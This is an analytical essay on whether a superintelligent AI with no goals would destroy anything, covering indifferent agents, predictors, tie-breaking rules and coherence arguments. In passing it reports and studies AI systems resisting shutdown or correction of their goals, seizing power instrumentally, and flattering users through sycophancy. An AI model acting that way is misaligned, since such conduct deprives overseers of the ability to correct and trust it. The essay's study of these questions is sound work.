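# Whether a superintelligent AI with no goals would destroy anything, and what objective would make it do so

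## What "no goals" can mean

In one recurring speculation about artificial intelligence, engineers build a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain, and give it no purpose. With nothing to do, the AI treats the world as a disturbance and removes all matter to make the universe quiet. Researchers have argued for about thirty years over whether an advanced AI might destroy humanity, but they have mostly discussed systems that have goals.

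The speculation also mistakenly treats an AI that removes matter to get quiet as having no goals. Such an AI prefers quiet to noise, and that preference is a goal. AISafety.info's introductory article *AI may pursue goals* describes the goals of AI agents as "some kinds of futures they seek out over other futures", and a silent universe is one kind of future. Without that preference, the AI would be indifferent between a noisy universe and an empty one.

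This mistake is easy to make, because a person with nothing to do in a noisy room does come to want silence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) warns against reading human motives into machines, using an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists found the women attractive and painted them as if any creature would. The speculation makes the same assumption about noise. Noise bothers people, but whether it bothers a machine depends on how the machine ranks states of the world, if it ranks them at all.

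The first question is what an AI without goals would do, and the second is what goal would make emptying the universe an AI's best plan. The first can't be answered until we define "no goals", and people use the phrase to mean at least three different things.

### The basic vocabulary

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count a system as superintelligent only if it would beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, on virtually any task. AlphaGo, which plays the board game go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, do not qualify because each excels in only one domain. According to the report, a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, so even an AI with the goal of removing all matter might be unable to do so.

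Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. This definition describes how well a system reasons without specifying its goals. He builds on that distinction in the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. Suppose Ana wants to spend Saturday with her brother, who lives in another town. Seeing him is her final goal, and setting an alarm and catching the train are instrumental goals. If he turns up at her door on Saturday morning, she can skip the train without regret, which suggests that catching it was only an instrumental goal.

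A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Say Ana gives the whole day with her brother 10, an evening with him 6, and no visit 0. The train gets her there for the day, but the railway cancels it one time in five, and then she does not get there at all. The bus always runs and always arrives in the evening. An expected utility maximizer picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility:

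$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of the outcome given the action, and $u(o)$ is its utility. The train scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and the bus scores 6, so Ana takes the train. If the railway cancelled every second train, the train would score 5 and she would take the bus.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that this is an assumption about how an agent pursues its goals, and that it fits any ranking of outcomes. A sister who dreaded the visit would reverse the numbers, do the same arithmetic and stay at home. A program can have a utility function in this sense without having feelings, as long as it chooses as the formula describes.

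### Indifference to every outcome

If Ana instead gives the train, the bus and staying in bed a 6 each, she becomes an indifferent agent, one whose utility function gives every outcome the same number. She can still reason as well as before and work out how often the railway cancels trains, but the answer no longer gives her a reason to prefer one option to another.

An example of such a system is a chess program whose author has scored a win, a draw and a loss all at zero. The program can search as deeply as before and find a forced mate in five, but it scores every legal move the same, in that position and all others. Its choice then depends on its tie-breaking rule, meaning whatever settles an agent's choice when its preferences do not, such as "take the first legal move on the list".

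Tarsney describes a system with such flat preferences as having "in effect, no final goals", and doubts that it is properly called an "agent". His model assigns these preferences probability zero because he wants to predict what agents do. But they are the literal reading of "an AI that wants nothing", and they raise the question of what a tie-breaking rule would select when some of the tied options are terrible.

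An observer could also have trouble recognizing indifference. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, on which a system is goal-directed to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimizing this utility function" predicts its behaviour well. By this definition, a mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze is more goal-directed than one that wanders at random. But if a black hole replaces the cheese, so that every path ends in the same place, random wandering looks the same as pursuit. The same is true of an indifferent agent in any environment, because it values the end of every path equally.

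### Systems that do not steer

The nineteenth-century entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre studied a wasp that leaves a captured cricket at the mouth of her burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes back out to fetch it. Each time Fabre moved the cricket while she was inside, she dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, about forty times in all. A wasp from another colony stopped doing this after two or three rounds and dragged the cricket straight in. *The Road to Wanting*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the two wasps to show the difference between following a script and acting toward an end. A goal-directed system resembles the second wasp because it keeps steering toward certain outcomes when circumstances change. Soares uses "wanting" in this behavioural sense in his 2023 essay *Ability to solve long horizon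 tasks correlates with wanting*.

Plenty of capable software does not act to move its environment toward a preferred state. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of a report by the engineer Eric Drexler imagines a superintelligent Google Translate, which would handle hundreds of languages and multilingual puns but would still be a translation app. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point about existing systems, such as classifiers and language models that have only learned to predict text.

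These systems are predictors, or close to it. A predictor estimates what is true or will happen, and does not choose its outputs for their effects. A forecaster that gives a 70 percent chance of rain because the pressure readings support that figure is a predictor. If it gives 70 percent to keep people indoors, it is an agent, even if the number is the same. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to build an honest predictor that is also highly capable. The method would train a system to estimate how probable a statement is given a fixed body of data, and would never reward it for what happens after somebody reads the estimate. Such a predictor could describe in detail how a liar would deceive someone, and the description would still be a forecast. This is only a proposal so far, and for one central step, sorting facts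 from mere claims in the training data, the paper gives requirements but no finished algorithm.

The phrase "no goals" can describe both an indifferent agent and a predictor, but the two produce their outputs differently. The chess program that gives every position the same score is an indifferent agent. It still works out where each move leads, and the results all score equally. A predictor doesn't select its outputs by where they lead, so ties of this kind don't arise.

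It is unclear whether a predictor could become superintelligent without starting to steer outcomes. Even if it could, people could make it part of an agent. AISafety.info notes that anyone can turn a good planning tool into an agent by telling it to keep finding actions that make some goal more likely and to carry them out. Tarsney describes the same arrangement for language models, and Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out someone using their predictor inside an agentic system.

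Rajcic and Søgaard would object to drawing a line between systems with goals and systems without them. When a mouse comes for a piece of cheese, it is unclear whether it wants that piece or any cheese, and whether it would still come if it could only eat tomorrow. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a high score shows only that a formal model fits the system it describes. This is a serious problem for borderline cases, but much less of a problem for distinguishing a translation app from a program that rewrites its plan each time someone blocks it.

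### Goals that nobody chose

A chatbot's makers may ask people to rate its answers and then adjust it toward the answers that rate well. Because people tend to like agreement, the chatbot can end up telling them that their bad ideas are good, even though nobody wrote "flatter the user" into the code. Researchers call this sycophancy, and Bengio and colleagues cite it as a current example of an AI departing from what its developers intend.

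They call the wider phenomenon implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. They see two likely sources. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, and training on ratings rewards outputs for their effect on the raters. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the same possibility among the standard reasons to expect goal-directed AI, before looking for weaknesses in the overall case.

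"No one gave it a goal" describes what the engineers did. Whether the system has a goal is a separate, empirical question. This is hard to check by observing the system, because one with a bad objective may behave well as long as good behaviour serves that objective, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out.

Writers disagree about how much such goals matter. In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), Drexler grants that language models learn goal-directed patterns from human text. He holds that these patterns depend on context and that developers can modify them, whereas survival organizes everything about an animal. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow goes further in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), arguing that an AI's apparent pursuit of a goal is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency.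 Fortnow may well be right about agency, but this settles little about danger. If training has produced a system that reliably steers toward some outcome, the effects are the same whether or not the system counts as an agent.

### Four ways to destroy something

"Destroy" can also mean several things. Suppose the wood beside Ana's railway line disappears. If a neighbour who hated the sight of trees cut it down, destruction was the end. If the railway felled it to straighten the track, destruction was a means. If the railway drained the valley for an embankment and the trees died, destruction was a side effect, because their death did nothing for the railway. If a spark from a locomotive set the wood alight, destruction was an accident.

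The speculation looks like the neighbour's case, but "quiet" could mean two things. If it means that nothing anywhere moves, the AI values an emptied universe for its own sake. If it means silence at the AI's own microphones, removing matter is only a means, and unplugging the microphones would be much easier.

Many researchers worry more about destruction as a means to another goal. Tarsney distinguishes an AI whose final goal is itself catastrophic from one that wipes people out so that they cannot threaten its power. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that an AI might also do so because people could build a rival superintelligence. The title refers to the claim that agents with very different final goals would share instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

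Benson-Tilsen and Soares summarize the older argument that even an AI with harmless goals could do serious harm as a side effect of pursuing them. Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* considers an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity. This is very different from indifference to every outcome, though the same word describes both. An AI that is indifferent to people can still care enormously about something else, and may then use up what people need to live.

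An AI can cause accidents without having a goal. For example, a predictor can wrongly report that a valve is safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes, along with deliberate misuse by people, from their safety argument. The argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors, which they do not expect to arise by chance. Stripping the universe of matter is surely one of those harms, because it would take an enormously long series of steps toward the same result, which a single mistake would not produce.

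The answer therefore depends on which meaning of "no goals" applies. An indifferent agent pursues nothing, so it cannot destroy anything as an end, as a means, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal. It could still do so by accident, or because its tie-breaking rule happened to select a destructive action. The dangers of a predictor are its errors and how people use its answers. A system with a goal that nobody chose could destroy things in any of the four ways, depending on the goal.

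### "Why are we sure that AI will 'want' something?"

In 2022 a member of an online forum about AI risk asked why an AI would do anything when nobody had asked it to. The member accepted that AI would soon reason better than people, would be able to act on the world, and might do great harm if somebody made a drastic request.

The replies answered questions other than the one asked. One argued that people want ever harder things done, and that systems able to do them in the open world will have to choose actions by their consequences, which is a forecast of what people will build. Another said that training on human feedback gives an AI wants from outside, which concerns goals that nobody chose. A third asked who would build a superintelligence and then have it do nothing. That reply took "no goals" to mean "produces no output", but the asker meant "starts nothing on its own" and explained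 that the AI would do what people asked of it.

Further down, two participants argued about whether Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, "wanted" to win, and whether a toaster "wants" to make toast. They moved on to AIXI, a theoretical model of a perfectly intelligent agent. One said AIXI would scheme to reach its reward button. The other replied that it has no reward and would only predict its input. AIXI does maximize reward, as Genewein and colleagues describe it. The pure predictor is a separate construction called Solomonoff induction. For several rounds, the two had argued about whether AIXI was dangerous while one pictured an agent and the other a predictor.

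A critic commenting on Soares's essay about wanting raised the same problem. If an AI "wants" X whenever it answers a request for X with plans that adapt to obstacles, the critic argued, then a different request changes what it wants. Arguments about AI risk need wants that are harder for people to change or test, and the critic accused Soares of treating the first kind as if it were the second. The charge is fair against anyone who concludes from an AI's competence alone that it will resist having its goals changed. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, similarly complains that "goal" covers both the fixed drives of evolved creatures and the narrow targets of software. He says that today's systems will sit there until the end of time if nobody asks them anything, which is reasonable for a language model awaiting a prompt but does not apply to an agent halfway through a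 long task.

Some of these disputes remain even when the terms are clear. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will see that it must survive to finish its task. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo replies, in effect, that a machine would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body to maintain. Hinton is talking about an instrumental goal and Di Paolo about a final one, so both could be right about the same machine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell disagrees with Hinton about the instrumental goal. She argues that a person who goes to fetch a cup of coffee does not first try to gather all the world's resources and make sure nobody can interfere, and she sees no good reason to assume an intelligent machine would.

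## What an agent indifferent to every outcome would do

Suppose an engineer builds a superintelligent planner and gives it a utility function with the same value, $c$, for every outcome. A galaxy full of people scores $c$, and so does an empty one. In the formula for expected utility, the constant comes out of the sum:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, c = c \sum_{o} P(o \mid a) = c$$

The last step works because the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to 1. The answer therefore doesn't depend on the action $a$. The planner may know exactly which action would kill everyone, but all of that knowledge is in $P(o \mid a)$, which doesn't affect the answer.

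Most of the standard worries about powerful AI don't apply to an indifferent agent. For any agent, the value of staying switched on is the expected utility it can get by staying on minus the expected utility it can get otherwise. An indifferent agent assigns the same utility $c$ to every outcome, so this value is $c - c = 0$. For the same reason, it gains nothing from a bigger data centre, money, knowledge, or keeping secrets from its operators. Tarsney shows that free information never takes any prospect away from an agent, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. An ordinary expected utility maximizer therefore has no reason to refuse free information, but an indifferent agent has no reason to accept it either.

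Tarsney's argument that agents tend to seek power concerns agents with randomly generated utility functions. He assigns probability zero to utility functions that value every outcome equally, and his strongest result depends on this assumption. The proof takes the best gamble available to an agent with little power and shows that, with more power, the agent could do better by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. An agent that likes all outcomes equally can't improve its gamble this way, so it gains nothing from the extra power. The assumption is not an estimate of how often people will build indifferent agents, since an engineer can deliberately assign every outcome the same utility.

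A theorem about off switches also leaves open what an indifferent agent would do. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley on an agent that can influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. Thornley makes six assumptions, including that the agent plans by working backward from its last choice. Under them, the agent compares the lottery (the possible outcomes and their probabilities) it faces if it is shut down with the one it faces if it isn't. It prevents the shutdown if it prefers to keep running, for example because it expects to do more good that way, and causes the shutdown if it prefers the other lottery. An indifferent agent has no preference between the two, so what it does about the button depends on its tie-breaking rule.

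### Equal rewards at every step

An engineer who tries to make a program indifferent by giving it a constant reward could easily choose the wrong constant. In reinforcement learning, a program acts in steps, receives a numerical reward at each one, and tries to collect the largest total it can. Suppose the reward is 1 at every step. The program collects 10 points if it runs for ten more steps but only 2 if somebody unplugs it after two, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

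*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses how AIXI and related idealized agents treat their own death. In its model, an agent is dead when it perceives nothing more and takes no more actions, and death is worth exactly 0. If rewards are never negative, an agent that knows how its environment works avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action as soon as it can, because 0 is better than any negative total. Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually leaves an agent's behaviour unchanged, but in this model it can turn an agent that protects itself into one that seeks its own death.

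These theorems assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value. When every action has a value of zero, Martin and colleagues see "no interesting decision" for the agent to make, and they leave out this case, which is the indifferent agent. To build one, an engineer has to set the agent's score to 0 at every step or make sure that a dead agent keeps getting exactly the score a living one would.

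### What a goal of zero predicts

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer what reward an agent is maximizing from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified a central difficulty they called degeneracy, in which many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal.

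Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's test for whether a reward function fits. Call a rule for what to do in each state a policy, $\pi$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward for each state, $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the policy and under the action, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The left side measures how much expected reward the agent would lose, starting from each state, if it took action $a$ once and then went back to its policy. A policy is optimal if no such detour would increase the expected reward. If $R$ is all zeros, the loss is zero for every detour from every policy, so the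 condition becomes $0 \ge 0$ and every policy is optimal, whether the robot never moves, builds hospitals or takes planets apart.

A null goal doesn't determine whether an agent will destroy things or stay still. That is the main result for speculation about a purposeless superintelligence. Anyone who says that such a machine would destroy everything, or sit still forever, has added something to its utility function or assumed a rule for choosing between equally good actions. The same result is a nuisance for people who want to learn what an expert driver is trying to do, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* lists the zero reward among the solutions that are "just silly".

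Amin and Singh also conclude that no series of experiments can establish that an agent's reward is something other than zero, because a reward of zero is consistent with anything the agent does. An indifferent agent may also happen to behave just like an agent with a real goal, so any method that always recognized indifference would sometimes misclassify an agent that does care about something. Amin and Singh settle for methods that identify every non-constant reward function but may return any answer when the true reward is constant.

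The result holds for agents that maximize only reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one common method, maximum entropy reinforcement learning, adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. If the reward is constant, the agent can increase only the bonus, so it does best by acting at random, and most behaviours are no longer optimal.

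That agent values variety in its own conduct, so it isn't strictly indifferent. When the reward is zero and the world has no chance events, Kim and colleagues' formula makes all possible futures equally likely. Suppose the agent can either switch itself off, which leaves it one possible future, or stay on and make ten more choices between two commands, which leaves it $2^{10}$, or 1,024. It will switch itself off about once in 1,025 runs, so an engineer who wanted a machine with no purpose and a bit of randomness would get one that almost always stays on.

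### Three ways to break the tie

In the old puzzle of Buridan's ass, a donkey stands between two equally good bales of hay and has no reason to prefer either. Ulatowski's *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass* includes the condition that the chooser prefers having one of the options to having neither. The donkey doesn't want to starve, so it has a reason to pick one. The indifferent agent has no such reason, because starving is worth $c$ to it, like every other outcome, so something in its program has to determine what it does.

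A program may break ties by a rule that nobody planned. The maximum function in many programming libraries returns the first of several equal entries, so a program with all-zero utilities may simply take the first action in its list. This differs from a lottery. In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking, where someone just takes one of several equally good options, from a formal lottery such as a coin toss. The difference matters a great deal in a machine that faces the same tie a million times, because a program that always takes the first entry will never reach the second, while a lottery with enough draws is likely to reach even a rare option.

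The rule that looks safest is to do nothing, so the planner sends no command when it finds a tie. Whether this is harmless depends on what the machine controls. If it controls a dam's floodgates, leaving them shut can flood a valley. The engineer also has to define "nothing". If it means repeating the last command, a truck that was accelerating when the tie arose will keep accelerating.

A second rule is to send low-level commands at random. Suppose the machine has a computer terminal, types 20 characters drawn at random from the 95 printable ones on an English keyboard, and presses Enter. The chance that it types one particular 20-character command is $1/95^{20}$, or about 3 in $10^{40}$. If it had made a billion attempts every second since the Big Bang, the chance that it would have typed that command at least once would be about one in eight trillion.

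The odds of typing a command at random depend on its length. A particular three-character command turns up about once in 860,000 attempts, and a random press on a control panel with ten buttons hits the worst button one time in ten. So a machine that acts at random could well do damage that takes one keystroke. Emptying the universe would take an immense number of commands in the right order, and getting the first few right by chance would not make the next ones any more likely.

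The third rule is a lottery among finished plans, and here the numbers look very different. The planner works out 1,000 complete plans, each of which would succeed, and draws one. If one of the 1,000 is catastrophic, a single draw selects it with a probability of 0.1 percent. Over 1,000 independent draws with the same odds, the chance of selecting a catastrophic plan at least once is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

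If one in 1,000 plans on the list is catastrophic and the planner draws at random, the chance that it has drawn at least one catastrophic plan passes one half at the 693rd draw. The one in 1,000 is only illustrative. The real share would depend on how the planner makes its list, and a list of ways to arrange a warehouse may contain no catastrophic plans.

Intelligence matters only under this third rule, in which the machine picks at random from finished plans. It has already put its full skill into every plan on the list, including the catastrophic one, and the random draw only decides which plan it uses. Random keystrokes from a superintelligence, by contrast, are no more dangerous than random keystrokes from any other source.

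But after the first step of a plan, the agent faces another tie, because nothing in its utility function favours finishing the plan. If it draws again before every step, it completes a fifty-step plan only by drawing that plan fifty times in a row. With 1,000 plans on the list, the probability of that is $10^{-150}$, or somewhat higher if other plans share some of the same steps. The third rule is dangerous only if the engineer also tells the machine to complete each plan it draws. With that instruction and a plan that provides for obstacles, the machine would look just like an agent that wanted the catastrophe. If it could still act afterwards, it would draw again, and its next plan might be to repair the damage.

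### A preference of one billionth

Now change a single entry in the engineer's table. Every outcome still scores $c$, except that an empty universe scores $c$ plus one billionth:

$$EU(a) = c + 10^{-9} \times P(\text{empty universe} \mid a)$$

The agent now ranks its actions only by how likely they are to empty the universe. It would choose a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of success over any plan with no chance.

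Even such a faint preference leads to the same behaviour as a strong one, because utilities have no absolute scale. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment. For example, the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If we subtract $c$ from every entry in the engineer's table and multiply by a billion, the empty universe scores 1 and everything else scores 0, but the agent behaves exactly as it did before.

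*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure with the same property. It gives a score of 0.19 to a mouse that heads for the cheese 80 percent of the time, 0.69 to one that always does, and 0 to one that moves at random. Doubling the utility of cheese, or dividing it by a billion, doesn't change the 0.19. The proof allows rescaling by any number except zero, which would remove the preference altogether.

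An engineer who aims for exact indifference and misses slightly may get an agent fully committed to some outcome. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Vaidyanath's review of a paper by Ng and Russell, describes a version of this problem. Ng and Russell could exclude the all-zero reward by requiring that the observed behaviour be the only optimal one, but some rewards arbitrarily close to zero would still qualify. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) likewise notes that very small changes to a reward function can change the best policy significantly.

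Rounding error alone can make an agent favor one action over another, even when every outcome has the same utility $c$. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999. If $c$ is 1, a program that adds up expected utilities this way will score an action with ten equally likely outcomes slightly below an action with one certain outcome. It will then choose the certain one every time, though the engineer never specified a preference for certainty. If $c$ is 0, this error can't occur, because every product in the sum is exactly zero.

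All of this assumes that the agent has no other preference competing with the billionth of a point it gains from an empty universe. Suppose it also slightly prefers to save electricity, and launching any plan uses electricity that it values at $10^{-12}$ points. Then a plan to empty the universe is worth launching only if its chance of success is above one in 1,000. Or suppose the agent gives one full point to any future with living people in it. Emptying the universe would lose it a point and gain it a billionth, so it would leave the universe alone and might work hard to protect the people. Similarly, a person's mild wish for silence seldom leads to anything drastic, because people have many other preferences and most of them are stronger.

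### Whether an indifferent agent is an agent

Tarsney doubts that a system that assigns every outcome the same utility is an agent. If that doubt is right, "an agent with no goals" may be a contradiction, and it would make little sense to ask what one would do.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

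The chess program that scores every result at zero fails this test. If somebody changes the rules so that the first legal move on the list forfeits the game, the program will still play that move, even though it has a perfectly accurate model of the new rules. A machine that always does nothing also fails, as does one that types at random. The machine that draws from finished plans is a harder case. If somebody changes the locks on a building, the machine's plans for getting inside change, and so do its actions when it draws one of those plans. It seems to pass by the wording of the definition, because it adapts its means to the world without preferring any end.

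Kenton and colleagues also consider how a system was created. They don't count a thermostat as an agent, because it would not adapt if its heater started to cool the room. But they do count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Similarly, an engineer who makes "do nothing" an indifferent machine's tie-breaking rule chooses it for its effects, and would choose another rule for a machine that runs a dam.

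The objection is right about the simpler rules, but a system does not have to be an agent to send commands. If the word "agent" requires preferences, the AI in the speculation is a planner attached to a tie-breaking rule, and what it does still depends on the rule.

### Giving it a goal

Agents with goals usually have a reason to keep them. Tarsney's example is a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it lets somebody turn it into a machine that wants as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so the change is bad by its present standard. An indifferent agent expects $c$ whether or not the change goes ahead, so it has no reason to resist.

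*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a way to build goal-directed agents that would neither block nor encourage changes to their values, at least in situations where their programmers told them to accept such changes. An agent indifferent to every outcome would be neutral about every change to its values without being designed that way, whether the change came from an engineer or a thief.

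An agent indifferent to every outcome has no motive to protect its code from changes, but it could still prevent them. A machine that does nothing would let people edit its code, whereas one that picks complete plans at random might carry out a plan that locks everyone out of the building.

An indifferent machine is also open to only one change of goal. Once someone gives it the goal of making paperclips, it will judge the next proposal by how many paperclips it expects to result, so it will count a switch to making stamps as a loss. If the engineer made a mistake in the paperclip goal, the machine will have a reason to stop anyone from correcting it.

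## Whether great intelligence requires goals

An engineer can make a planner indifferent by filling its utility table with a single number. Some writers on AI risk doubt that anything very intelligent could go without a definite goal, whatever its engineer intended. Their best-known argument comes from decision theory and has four steps:

1. Somebody can lead an agent with incoherent preferences into a sure loss, through a series of trades that each look acceptable to it.
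2. A superintelligence would see this coming and make its preferences coherent.
3. By a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, an agent with coherent preferences acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.
4. A superintelligence therefore has a goal.

Philosophers call this a coherence argument. *Absolutist AI* (2023), a paper about machines that treat some acts as off limits regardless of the consequences, lists Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro among those who have made it.

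### Sure losses and the four axioms

Suppose Ana prefers a weekend at the coast to one in the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the coast. She has a ticket to the coast and will pay one euro for any swap she likes. For a euro each time, a dealer swaps her coast ticket for one to the city, then that for one to the mountains, then that for one to the coast. She now has the ticket she started with and three euros less, and the dealer can begin again. This series of trades is called a money pump.

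Ana's preferences break transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The theorem assumes this and three other axioms. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Continuity requires that, if the agent ranks three options from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to it as the middle one. Independence requires that, if the agent prefers A to B, it keeps that preference when we mix the same chance of some third outcome into both.

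Continuity lets us turn a ranking into numbers. Suppose Ana says she would be indifferent between the bus and the train to her brother's town if the train were 60 percent reliable. Then an evening with him is worth 6 to her, on a scale where a whole day is worth 10 and no visit is worth 0. If she obeys all four axioms, numbers found this way also predict her choices among more complicated gambles.

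People often violate the independence axiom. Many would rather have a certain million dollars than a gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. The two choices differ only in an 89 percent chance that yields one million in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the person takes. This is the Allais paradox, which *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* mentions as a case where maximizing expected utility goes against intuition.

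A designer can more easily make a machine obey the axioms. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) applies them to an AI whose outcomes are whole histories of what it did and observed. If the designer ranks all the histories without gaps or circles, assigns them numbers in that order and has the AI value each gamble by the average of those numbers, weighted by probability, then continuity and independence follow automatically. This shows how to build an expected utility maximizer, but not that a very intelligent system has to be one.

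### An agent that cannot rank everything

Completeness is the most disputed of the axioms. Suppose Ana has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo and can't rank them. An extra 50 euros a month in Lisbon wouldn't settle the matter, so she isn't indifferent between them. She accepts Lisbon with the extra 50. Somebody then offers her Oslo, and she switches because she doesn't think it worse. Then somebody offers her Lisbon without the 50, and she switches again for the same reason. She ends up with a job she ranks below the one she first accepted.

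*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's version of the coherence argument the most extensive. Gustafsson uses a money pump to argue for completeness and then relies on completeness to argue for the other three axioms, so examples like Ana's matter to his arguments for all four.

But nothing forced Ana to make the second switch. *Absolutist AI* grants that agents who violate completeness may pursue a losing strategy but denies that anyone can show they must. Thornley argued in 2023 that such an agent can protect itself by never taking an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Ana turned down Lisbon with the 50 euros, so under this policy she would refuse Lisbon without them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* credits Petersen with a formal rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. The same paper reports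 that many decision theorists require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without contradiction, as Ana's could.

A defender of the coherence argument could answer that the gaps in Ana's ranking get filled as she chooses. Once she has moved to Oslo, she acts as if she ranked it above plain Lisbon. That's true, but if the offers had come in a different order, she would have acted as if she ranked Lisbon above plain Oslo, and no single ranking of the jobs predicts both.

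The second step of the argument, where the superintelligence makes itself coherent, also has problems. An agent loses nothing to a money pump unless somebody offers it the trades. The philosopher Adam Bales has argued, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports, that behaving as an expected utility maximizer can have substantial drawbacks and brings only limited benefits. Training also doesn't always push a system toward coherence. *Absolutist AI* points out that coherence arguments assume developers reward a system only for outcomes, and that a developer could also penalize a forbidden act whatever its results. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists Bales and Thornley among those who dispute how far the coherence theorems apply to future AI systems.

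None of this shows that a superintelligence could lack goals. Ana cannot rank the Lisbon and Oslo offers, but she would work hard to avoid losing both. An AI with gaps in its ranking could also work hard to prevent some outcomes, and that could make it dangerous.

### A utility function for any behaviour

Suppose we grant all four axioms anyway. Rohin Shah, a researcher in AI safety, argues that very little follows about goals, because any behaviour at all maximizes some utility function over whole histories. Take a robot arm that twitches to the left every ten seconds, and define

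$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in history } h \text{ is the one the arm's program selects} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The arm's expected utility is 1 if it twitches as its program dictates and 0 if it does anything else. The arm is therefore a perfect expected utility maximizer, but knowing this doesn't help anyone predict what it will do next. A reader of Shah's essay *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* described a screwdriver in the same way, as a perfect optimizer for passing on whatever turning force a hand applies to it.

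The natural fix is to allow only utility functions about things in the world, such as money. Then Ana's three euros are a real loss, and an agent that keeps paying to go in circles is doing badly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* likewise holds that coherence is uninformative without some limit on which utility functions are allowed. But an agent that aimed to go round the circle of trades got what it wanted for its three euros. To rule that agent out, the defender has to assume that a superintelligence cares about how the world turns out, which the argument was supposed to prove.

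An agent that is indifferent between all options is coherent but pursues nothing. Its preferences are complete because it ranks every pair of options as a tie, and transitive because it never strictly prefers one option to another. They also satisfy continuity and independence, since every gamble is exactly as good to it as every other. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem therefore gives it a constant utility function. A dealer could take all its money, and it would be no worse off by its own standard.

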